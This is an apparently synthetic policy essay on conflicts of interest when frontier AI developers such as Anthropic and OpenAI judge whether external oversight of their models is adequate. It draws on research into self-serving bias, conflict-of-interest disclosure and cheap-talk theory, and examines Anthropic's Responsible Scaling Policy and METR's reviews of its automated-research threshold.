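# Conflicts of interest when frontier AI developers judge whether external oversight is adequate

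## What is being judged, and who judges it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group changes as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It defines the developer as a company that trained the system from scratch or significantly extended what it can do. This excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model.

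An external oversight regime is the set of rules, reviewers and powers outside a company that check and can constrain its AI development. It can include testing, in which outsiders run a model and try to get dangerous behaviour out of it, such as help with a biological weapon. It can also include broader audits, in which auditors check a company's claims and practices against a standard, using information the public cannot see. Incident reporting requires the company to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts, as American drug makers have needed approval before sale since a poisonous medicine killed over 100 people in 1937. A government may also have the power to block or reverse a release.

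Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for most of this list in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A third party independent of the company would have to test models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The testers could be a public agency like the one that certifies aircraft, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

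### Two questions that are easy to confuse

From here on, "adequacy judgement" means a judgement about whether the regime checking a model is good enough to rely on. This is a separate question from whether the model is safe.

Brundage and colleagues give a sample answer to the question about models: in a three-week evaluation, the testers found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) answers the question about regimes for a proposed American framework. The framework's centrepiece is a mandatory evaluation before release by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Without needing to examine any model, the institute concluded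 that the requirement would bind only so far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

An inadequate oversight regime may approve a model that happens to be harmless, and a sound regime may receive a dangerous model, which its reviewers should then stop. Test results and safeguards are evidence about the model, whereas the regime's quality depends on the reviewers' powers, competence, access and independence. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. A judgement that the regime is adequate, by contrast, usually covers models that nobody has built yet, so a mistake in it affects every model the regime reviews.

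Audits of whole companies somewhat blur the distinction between judging a developer and judging the oversight of that developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, since testing a model in isolation reveals only part of the risk. This is a large improvement on testing alone, but the auditors are still judging the developer. Judging whether they saw enough and were independent enough for their opinion to be worth having is a separate task.

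Industry guidance tends to focus on models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three uses for third-party assessment: confirming a developer's own results, testing its safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. The forum excludes wider auditing and regulatory compliance from its scope, and developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. This scope is reasonable for a technical guide, but a company could follow the guide fully and still not know whether its arrangements would catch a problem that its own staff had missed.

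Confusing the questions leads people to rely on oversight that they shouldn't. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that badly designed scrutiny can be worse than uninformative, because it creates a false sense of security. Their example is Enron, the American energy company whose outside auditors failed to report a continuing fraud. Investors who were reassured that Enron had auditors were relying on a mistaken judgement that the auditing was adequate.

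### Why the developer needs an answer first

Legislators, insurers, customers and employees all have reason to ask whether oversight is good enough. The developer usually has to answer that question before any of them do, because it has the model. Its staff know roughly what the model can do before outsiders know it exists, and they must decide what to do next.

Broadly, the company can proceed on its own assessment, defer to outsiders by submitting the model and accepting their decision, or hold back until better oversight exists. Each choice depends on a judgment about existing oversight. Deferring makes sense only if the outsiders are competent and have enough access. Holding back makes sense if existing oversight is inadequate and something better is plausibly coming. A company that proceeds on its own must think either that existing checks are adequate or that their flaws are not serious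 enough to justify stopping.

Anthropic has publicly judged whether external oversight is adequate, and its view has changed. According to Amodei, the company favoured transparency requirements in earlier years because nobody yet knew which tests would matter and a premature law might have missed the real risks. It therefore backed state laws in California, New York and Illinois that centred on disclosing safety procedures and reporting serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had arrived and disclosure was no longer enough, which shows that developers do not always judge existing rules adequate.

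However, finding the regime inadequate does not commit a company to waiting. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic's reporting system lets the company signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The argument has some force, but it also means that a finding of inadequacy may not change what the company does.

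In the same document, Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties would need the power to enforce their judgments. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. If nobody can require a developer to do so, whether the model is held back depends on the developer's willingness.

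### Five decisions inside one judgement

The certifier is the person or body whose judgement of adequacy counts. That judgement consists of several decisions, which different people can make. Anderljung and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on algorithmic audits, list four matters over which a developer must give up some control for scrutiny to be independent: who the scrutineers are and how they are paid, what they may investigate, what they may see, and what happens to the results. Their list concerns the scrutiny of models. Adapting it to the scrutiny of an oversight regime, and separating out the verdict and later changes, gives five decisions.

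1. Criteria: what must a regime include before it counts as good enough? One might insist on a power to block releases, or settle for a right to publish findings.
2. Choice of reviewer: who compares the regime with the criteria, and who appoints and pays that reviewer?
3. Evidence: what may the reviewer see, and how much of it may the public see afterwards?
4. Verdict: who declares the regime adequate or inadequate, and what follows from the declaration?
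5. Revision: who may change the criteria or reopen the verdict, and on what grounds?

Larkfield, an invented company, has promised to release its next model only under adequate external oversight. Its policy team writes criteria that require a qualified outside body to test each model before release and require Larkfield to report serious incidents. The team considers requiring that somebody be able to block a release, but drops the idea because nobody has that power where Larkfield operates, so the company could never meet the condition. Larkfield then hires a consultancy it has used before to check the arrangements. The consultants read the testing contract and the final test reports, but they do not see the emails in which the testers asked for three more weeks, because those emails discuss an unannounced product. They report that the criteria are met, with a reservation about time. The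 chief executive reads the report, weighs the reservation and declares the oversight adequate. Four months later, the testers fall behind on the following model, and Larkfield amends its criteria so that testing need only have started, not finished, by the day of release.

Nobody in this story lied. A sensible manager could justify each step, and the consultants did honest work with what they had. But nobody outside Larkfield could have stopped it from reaching the answer that suited it.

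Moving just one of the decisions outside Larkfield might not have helped much. A retired judge giving the verdict would still have applied Larkfield's criteria to evidence Larkfield selected. If a legislature had written strict criteria, Larkfield could still have looked for a lenient reviewer. Anderljung and colleagues observe that whoever controls access can in practice veto the whole exercise. Control over revision gives a company similar power, because it can rewrite a strict standard when the standard becomes inconvenient.

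Whether revising a standard is suspect depends on who can amend it and whether that party gains from a looser one. Some revision is necessary, because a standard that nobody could amend would soon be useless in a field moving this fast. Revisions can also make a standard stricter. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, and some of the changes tightened the checks on the company. In April 2026, for instance, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its shareholders, the power to approve the choice of external reviewers.

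### A conflict of interest is a fact about a position

In its standard sense, "conflict of interest" describes a person's situation, not their character, so saying that the people who run AI companies have one is not an accusation. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, defines it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's welfare and the secondary interest might be a fee from a drug company. The conflict exists whether or not the fee has any effect.

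When a developer judges whether external oversight is adequate, the primary interest is the public's interest in a correct answer. The secondary interests, none of them shameful, include revenue, market position and the wish to be first. Brundage and colleagues say developers have a structural conflict of interest because they pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging when their own systems are too risky to release. They are writing about model safety, but their description fits judgements about oversight at least as well, because a stricter regime can delay every later model as well as the current one.

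The National Academies give several reasons to consider a decision-maker's interests, although conflicted decision-makers often argue that outsiders should judge only the decision itself. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Many of the people affected cannot assess the decision, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions also have reasonable arguments on each side, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the decision-maker. All of these reasons apply to a judgement about whether reviewers would catch a danger that has not yet appeared.

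The medical definition does not fit AI developers perfectly. Doctors accept a duty to put patients first, whereas everyone expects a company that merely sells a product to act in its own interest. The definition applies to a developer when it takes on the role of judge, for example by promising to proceed only if oversight is adequate and then deciding for itself whether that condition is met.

The National Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties pull in different directions. A developer that fears handing the lead to careless rivals may sincerely see its choice as a conflict of obligation, between a duty to be cautious and a duty to stay in the race. But staying in the race also serves its financial interest, so it is very hard for outsiders, and perhaps for the developer itself, to tell which consideration drove the choice.

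In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower industry while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still asks whether the AI industry should police itself.

### Who certifies the certifier?

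If the developer's stake disqualifies it from judging the regime, someone else must do so, and that judge will have its own interests or limitations. An audit firm wants the next contract. A government agency may lack expertise, or answer to ministers who want a national champion. This leads to a regress problem, in which each certifier seems to need certifying by another body.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to supervise financial auditors after Enron and other scandals. The AI version would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. To protect the new body from influence by companies, auditors and governments, they propose several sources of funding, board members whom more than one government can appoint and remove, and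 substantial representation from outside both the AI and the auditing industries.

People rely on certified aircraft every day, so the regress argument is too strong if it implies that nobody can ever rely on any overseer. It is more useful to ask whether each added layer of oversight removes more of the conflict than it introduces. For example, a second reviewer who depends on the same company for income adds cost but does little to reduce the conflict.

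The chain of oversight can also lead back to the companies being overseen. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework that shares its title with Amodei's essay, calls on governments and industry to set the standards for independent evaluators, so the companies under review would help decide who is fit to review them. Because an oversight body with legal powers may take years to create, Brundage and colleagues look in the meantime to pressure from customers, investors, insurers and the AI companies themselves.

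## How a stake in the answer distorts the judgement

No oversight regime will catch every dangerous model, so anyone who calls a regime adequate accepts some chance that it will fail. The chance they should accept depends on what they gain by going ahead and what they lose if the regime fails. Developers and the public stand to gain and lose different amounts, so they can disagree about whether a regime is adequate even if they agree on every fact about it.

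### A cutoff for accepting oversight

Let q be the chance that a regime lets through a model that then causes a catastrophe. Let G be what a party gains if development goes ahead under that regime instead of waiting for a better one. On average, the party gains by accepting the regime if G is greater than q times the harm the party itself would suffer in a catastrophe.

Suppose a catastrophe would do total harm H, and the developer would bear a share s of it through lost business, lawsuits and so on. A developer that gains G then accepts any regime under which the probability of catastrophe, q, is below G/(sH). The public as a whole bears all of H, so if it also gains G, its cutoff is G/H.

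Suppose G is $10 billion, H is $1,000 billion and s is 0.02. The developer would lose $20 billion in a catastrophe, so its cutoff is 10/20, or 50%, while the public's is 10/1,000, or 1%. A regime with a 10% chance of failing is worthwhile for the developer, which risks an average loss of $2 billion to gain $10 billion, but the public's average loss is $100 billion. The developer and the public disagree about every regime with a chance of failure between 1% and 50%, even though neither has made a mistake.

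The assumption that the developer and the public gain the same amount is unrealistic. Customers, patients and other businesses may benefit from a model in ways that earn the developer nothing. If the public gains $50 billion, its cutoff rises to 5%. It would have to gain $500 billion, fifty times as much as the developer, for its cutoff to reach the developer's 50%. The public may also gain less than the developer. If $6 billion of the developer's $10 billion is business taken from a rival with a similar product, the public gains only $4 billion, and its cutoff falls to 0.4%.

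The developer's cutoff matches the public's when its share of the benefits equals its share of the harm, for example when both are 2%. A developer that collected 1% of the benefits and bore 2% of the harm would be too cautious. So developers aren't always reckless in this model, but they have the public's cutoff only by coincidence.

Changing s, with the developer's gain still at $10 billion, has a large effect:

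| Developer's share of the harm | Developer's own loss | Developer's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 billion | None: it accepts any regime |
| 2% | $20 billion | 50% |
| 10% | $100 billion | 10% |
| 50% | $500 billion | 2% |
| 100% | $1,000 billion | 1% |

The developer's share of the harm also depends on the size of the disaster, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has. Suppose the developer has only $20 billion to lose. If the total harm were ten times larger, at $10,000 billion, the developer would still lose $20 billion and its cutoff would still be 50%, while the public's would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The gap between the two cutoffs is therefore widest for the worst disasters, which are the main reason for overseeing frontier AI.

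### The bias can run both ways

In these examples, the developer calls weak oversight adequate so that it can proceed. A developer can also have reason to reject good oversight.

A regulator that can block releases might have only a 0.1% chance of letting a catastrophe through. The public should accept this regulator, since its average loss would be $1 billion against a gain of $10 billion. For the developer, though, G must also include the cost of being regulated. If reviews would delay its products and cost it $12 billion, its net gain is minus $2 billion, and it would reject the regulator however low q is. It does better to call the regulator incompetent and keep judging itself. Some such complaints will be true, which makes the self-serving ones harder to spot.

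A developer might also call the existing rules too weak because stricter ones would hurt its rivals more than itself, a motive familiar from theories of regulatory capture. That answer may well be correct, even though self-interest favours it. A developer's call for stricter rules is therefore poor evidence either that it has set its interests aside or that it is trying to harm competitors. Outsiders can't correct for the bias by assuming that developers are always too lenient, because they would need to know which interest is strongest at the time.

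### Why sincerity does not cure it

No one in the model lies, but the developer can report q exactly and still reach a verdict that the public would reject, because the word "adequate" doesn't show what cutoff the developer used.

Some people who run AI companies presumably care about more than the company's finances. Somebody who gave full weight to harm done to strangers would apply the public's cutoff of 1%, whatever the company stood to lose. But they would still have to estimate q. If wishful thinking led them to estimate half the true figure, they would accept regimes with a true failure rate of up to 2%, and if they estimated a tenth of it, up to 10%. Several experiments suggest that having a side shifts honest people's estimates.

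In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) asked pairs of participants to negotiate over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony. Before negotiating, they guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000 of the answer, $30,560. They also named the settlement that they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the case, and others only afterwards. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the timing should matter because it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. As predicted, pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often than pairs who learned them afterwards.

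*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that, across a series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses about the award averaged almost twice those of defendants. It also describes an earlier study of fair pay, in which one person had supposedly worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. People in the ten-hour role thought $35.24 was fair pay for the longer shift, while those in the seven-hour role thought $30.29 was.

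The effect on settlement is less certain than it might appear from these figures. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a much smaller effect in the same direction, and their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous. However, they also found that participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the drop in settlements they observed.

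The evidence that roles change predictions is stronger. In Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, each randomly assigned to be an advocate for the government, an advocate for the defendant, or a justice. Afterwards, over 50% of the government's advocates predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of the defendant's advocates. The justices fell in between. In most of the classes, students had known their role for 40 minutes or less, and nobody gained anything from a wrong prediction. Reminding some students to answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe a similar result from an investigation of a university cheating case, where participants favoured their assigned side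 despite instructions to be fair and objective.

Students might be easier to sway than experienced professionals. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved 29% of its accounts, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. However, the manipulation was very weak, since there was no real client. The auditors also had good reason to guard against bias, because they had recently come from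 Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and the consent form told them that the study was about auditor independence and bias.

In a second experiment, the same researchers recruited 112 people to act as buyers and sellers of a company or as their agents. The agents gave public advice to their clients and then privately estimated the company's value, earning extra money if their estimate came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents privately put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but underestimated by how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, but those estimates were $2.9 million above the experts' figure. Buyers' agents reported a bias of about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below it.

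Paying agents according to their client's result did not make their private estimates significantly more biased than paying them a fixed fee. In a third experiment, getting to know the client personally made no significant difference either. These null results count against the idea that bias grows in proportion to the money at stake. But each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, and the sums were a few dollars, so the results are weak evidence of what a stake of billions would do. Acting for a client was enough to bias the agents' estimates. A developer's safety staff could have fixed salaries and no shares and still interpret the evidence in the company's favour.

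Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the process by which professionals become compromised without noticing. If they are right, asking a developer's managers whether they are acting in good faith will reveal little, because biased managers can truthfully say yes.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced self-serving bias far more than telling them about it. When Babcock and colleagues told some negotiators about the bias, it had no effect. The negotiators expected their opponents to show the bias but thought they were immune themselves. In an experiment with 49 pairs of business students, 35% of pairs who had not listed the weaknesses in their case failed to settle, compared with 4% of pairs who had. The average gap between the two sides' guesses about the award was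 about $4,700 with the list and about $21,800 without it. Before it reaches a verdict, a developer could likewise write down how the oversight it prefers would fail. That might improve its estimate of q, but it would not affect the cutoff.

### When disclosing the conflict makes advice worse

People often respond to a conflict of interest by declaring it and letting the audience make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can backfire. They had 147 students play a game as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each one. Estimators, who earned more for accurate guesses, saw the jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and read an adviser's suggestion before guessing.

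Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports what advisers suggested to estimators about the value of jars that held $18.16 on average. When advisers earned more if the estimators were accurate, they suggested $16.48 on average. When they earned more if the estimators guessed high, and the estimators didn't know this, the average suggestion was $20.16. It rose to $24.16 when a note in large type told the estimators about the incentive. Advisers also gave private estimates, which they were paid to make accurate. Their public advice was $3.32 above these estimates when the conflict was hidden and over $7 above when it was disclosed.

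*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two mechanisms that could explain the increase. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about slanted advice because the audience has been warned.

Audiences could correct for this bias by discounting the advice, but they generally discount it too little. To get the amount right, they would need to know how far the incentive had moved this particular adviser, which is hard even for an expert. Cain also reports an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too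 low. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect.

Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure does reduce bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three of them: one in which advisers could build a reputation, one in which the audience could punish bad advice, and one that invoked a professional norm of putting clients first. They object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain co-wrote the paper that reported the original finding and so has an interest in defending it, but the objection is specific and much of it is conceded in one of the three studies. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and gave advisers reputations to protect. They too found that mandatory disclosure can make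 matters worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Disclosure seems to work best where bad advice soon comes to light, but a bad judgement about AI oversight can easily go unnoticed. If a regime has a 10% chance of failing, then nine times out of ten nothing goes wrong, and the developer that called it adequate appears to have been right. The evidence suggests that a developer's verdict isn't safe to rely on just because the developer has frankly admitted a commercial stake, but it doesn't suggest that developers should hide their interests.

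### What an interested expert can credibly say

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a related problem in 1982. An expert knows something that a listener needs to know, but wants the listener to act differently from how a fully informed listener would choose to act. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert can then communicate only in broad categories, which get broader as the two parties' interests diverge, until the listener learns nothing.

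A standard simplified version of their model shows why. The regime's quality is scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely at the outset. The public wants its reliance on the regime to match the score, while the developer always wants that reliance to be 0.1 higher. If the public believed whatever score the developer announced, a developer that knew the score was 0.5 would announce 0.6. The public would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the developer would announce 0.7, and exact scores would soon give the public no information.

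The developer can still credibly make two vague statements, however, "poor" for scores below 0.3 and "good" for scores above it. If the public hears "poor", it assumes the middle of that range, 0.15, and if it hears "good", it assumes 0.65. A developer whose true score is exactly 0.3 wants the public to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two words. With any lower score it prefers to say "poor", and with any higher score "good". The developer therefore has no reason to lie, but the public learns very little. If the developer wanted the public to act on a score 0.25 above the true one, instead of 0.1, even these two statements would no longer be credible.

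The cutoff model leads to a similar problem. A developer with a cutoff of 50% will honestly call any regime with q below 50% adequate. If the public initially thinks every value of q is equally likely, it learns from "adequate" only that q is between 0 and 50%, or 25% on average. A public with a cutoff of 1% should not accept the regime on that basis. "Inadequate" would be more informative, because a developer that wants to proceed has no reason to say it unless the regime is terrible. But if the developer might also want to avoid a strict regulator or burden its rivals, "inadequate" becomes much less informative too.

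Crawford and Sobel assume that experts are purely selfish and that listeners are shrewd. Real professionals often have a conscience, as Cain points out, so they may communicate more than the theory predicts. But listeners in the disclosure experiments were too trusting, so a biased verdict can do harm in practice that it could not do in the theory. Crawford and Sobel's result also applies only to claims that nobody can check.

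### "Developers know most, and they would suffer too"

Developers can reasonably reply that they should be trusted to make this judgement. They understand their models better than any outsider does, and they have a reason to be careful because a catastrophe would hurt them as well.

Having more to lose raises s. If a catastrophe would cause $1,000 billion of total harm and destroy a company worth $200 billion, s is 0.2 and the company's cutoff falls from 50% to 5%. But this assumes that the gain from proceeding is still $10 billion. A company ten times larger may well gain ten times as much from its next model, and a gain of $100 billion would bring its cutoff back to 50%.

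Executives might die in the worst disasters along with everyone else. Each person would then have roughly the same thing to lose, but those with more to gain would accept a higher risk. Suppose a founder would accept a 2% risk of death in exchange for the wealth and place in history they expect. A bystander whose gain is worth a hundredth as much would accept a risk of only 0.02%, so the founder can sincerely fear the catastrophe and still be willing to run a hundred times the risk.

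Whether the developer's superior knowledge helps depends on what there is to know. With the original numbers, suppose a regime is equally likely to be sound, with a 0.2% chance of failure, or flawed, with a 20% chance, and only the developer can tell which. Both figures are below the developer's cutoff of 50%, so it accepts the regime either way and its knowledge doesn't affect the verdict. The public gains $8 billion on average if the regime is sound and loses $190 billion if it is flawed, so leaving the decision to the developer costs the public an average of $91 billion. If the regime were rejected without anyone knowing which kind it was, the public would lose only the gain it might have had from a sound one.

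Now suppose the flawed regime has an 80% chance of failure. The developer rejects it as too dangerous even for itself, and accepts the sound one. The public gains $4 billion on average by deferring to the developer, more than it could gain on its own. So the reply is right about oversight so bad that the developer fears for its own survival, but wrong about the large range of regimes that are bad for the public and tolerable for the company.

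One compromise is to apply the public's cutoff to the developer's estimate of q, but this works only to the extent that outsiders can check the estimate. A developer that knows the public will reject anything above 1% has a reason to report a lower number, and its staff may sincerely believe that number.

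## Where developers' policies and current law leave the verdict to the developer

Outsiders can check a developer's estimates only if a rule or promise allows it. Developers wrote most of these rules for themselves, and the main laws mainly require them to publish such rules and follow them. Outsiders therefore have several opportunities to comment on a developer's decisions, but very few in which they make the decision themselves.

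Most clauses in these policies concern whether a model is safe enough, rather than whether oversight is adequate. But a company that requires external review only above some threshold is also making a judgement about oversight, because it has decided that its own checks are adequate below that threshold.

### Who decides under Anthropic's policy

The version of Anthropic's RSP that took effect on July 8, 2026 requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the dangers the company's models pose, the precautions against those dangers, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's own experts write the report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment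 is adequate and what the company does next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards.

Anthropic might argue that its models add little danger because other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the report as well as the two executives. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides how large a role the argument played. The executives who would need the extra approval also sign off the report, so they have some control over how important the argument looks. The board and the Trust receive every report and could object if they thought the executives had played the argument down.

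Anthropic must get external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can find that the public version leaves out too much. But Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable, because a model counts as such only "if we conclude" that it has crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

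Anthropic must arrange an external review of any Risk Report if the Trust asks for one, whether or not the two conditions are met. This is probably the strongest check in the policy, since it doesn't depend on what management concludes about the model, but it is weakened because the review may be private.

The timing also favours the company. External reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, usually after the executives have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the company may already have acted. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier, but even an early reviewer could only criticise the reasoning, publish disagreements and recommend changes. A separate, roughly annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

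One phrase in the policy requires a judgement about external oversight. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most dangerous models protect them against theft at roughly "SL4", a demanding security level defined by the research organisation RAND. The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a "credible" governance regime. Developers that are all subject to such a regime would not need to treat one another as potential thieves, so less security would be enough.

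Anthropic doesn't define "credible" or say who judges it. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so by default the decision would fall to an Anthropic employee. This matters little for now. The word appears in recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, and no regime today binds the foreign intelligence services that a developer would most fear. It would matter a great deal if the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's laboratories, because a company that found the agreement credible could then justify weaker, cheaper defences against Chinese state hackers.

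The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy. The board only has to consult the Trust before approving them, so the Trust can't block a new definition of the models that need reviewing, even though it can reject a reviewer. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

### Had Anthropic's models crossed the line?

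A model can meet the threshold for automated research by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold can also be met if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the rate fits two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

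In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its latest model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the evidence behind that month's Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because the models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Those staff knew more about the models than almost anybody else, but they also worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer. The experiments on role-induced bias give some reason to worry that their position could have biased their answers, even if all 16 answered honestly.

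By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version of its Risk Report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that this version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. If that figure were 2% too low, the true speedup would be above two.

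METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, after seeing the private report and much other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The two findings are compatible. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. METR and Anthropic agreed about how dangerous the models were but disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold. That disagreement matters because the policy classifies a model that crosses its threshold for automated research as "highly capable", which can make external review compulsory.

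When the evidence is this close, the result depends on how the policy treats uncertainty, which used to count against Anthropic and now tends to count in its favour. The October 2024 version of its RSP required an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. Under the current wording, a model counts as highly capable only once the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold. A figure of 1.97 with a wide margin of error would be hard to describe as sufficiently far from 2, but it doesn't compel anyone to conclude that the model is past 2. The comparison is imperfect because the older requirement led to stronger safeguards rather than the present kind of external review.

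Anthropic also revised the threshold on July 8, a week before the date of the models that METR considered. Under the revised wording, AI that keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed does not meet the threshold. The change is defensible because the threshold is meant to identify self-reinforcing progress, and Anthropic explained the change publicly. But it narrowed a threshold that Anthropic itself applies, when the company's own estimates were approaching that threshold.

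By the autumn, it may have been easier to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the confidential evidence, believes that it already has. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, probably now mostly because of automation. In a prospectus filed that same week, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more cautious, noting that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't determine for themselves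 whether it has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR extensive access without having publicly concluded that its models had crossed the policy's threshold. The public knows about the disagreement because of that choice. A less open company with the same policy and evidence could have concluded that its models had not yet crossed the threshold and, unless its trust intervened, shown outsiders nothing.

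### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks and is separate from its framework for meeting legal obligations. It defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions, so everyone involved answers to OpenAI.

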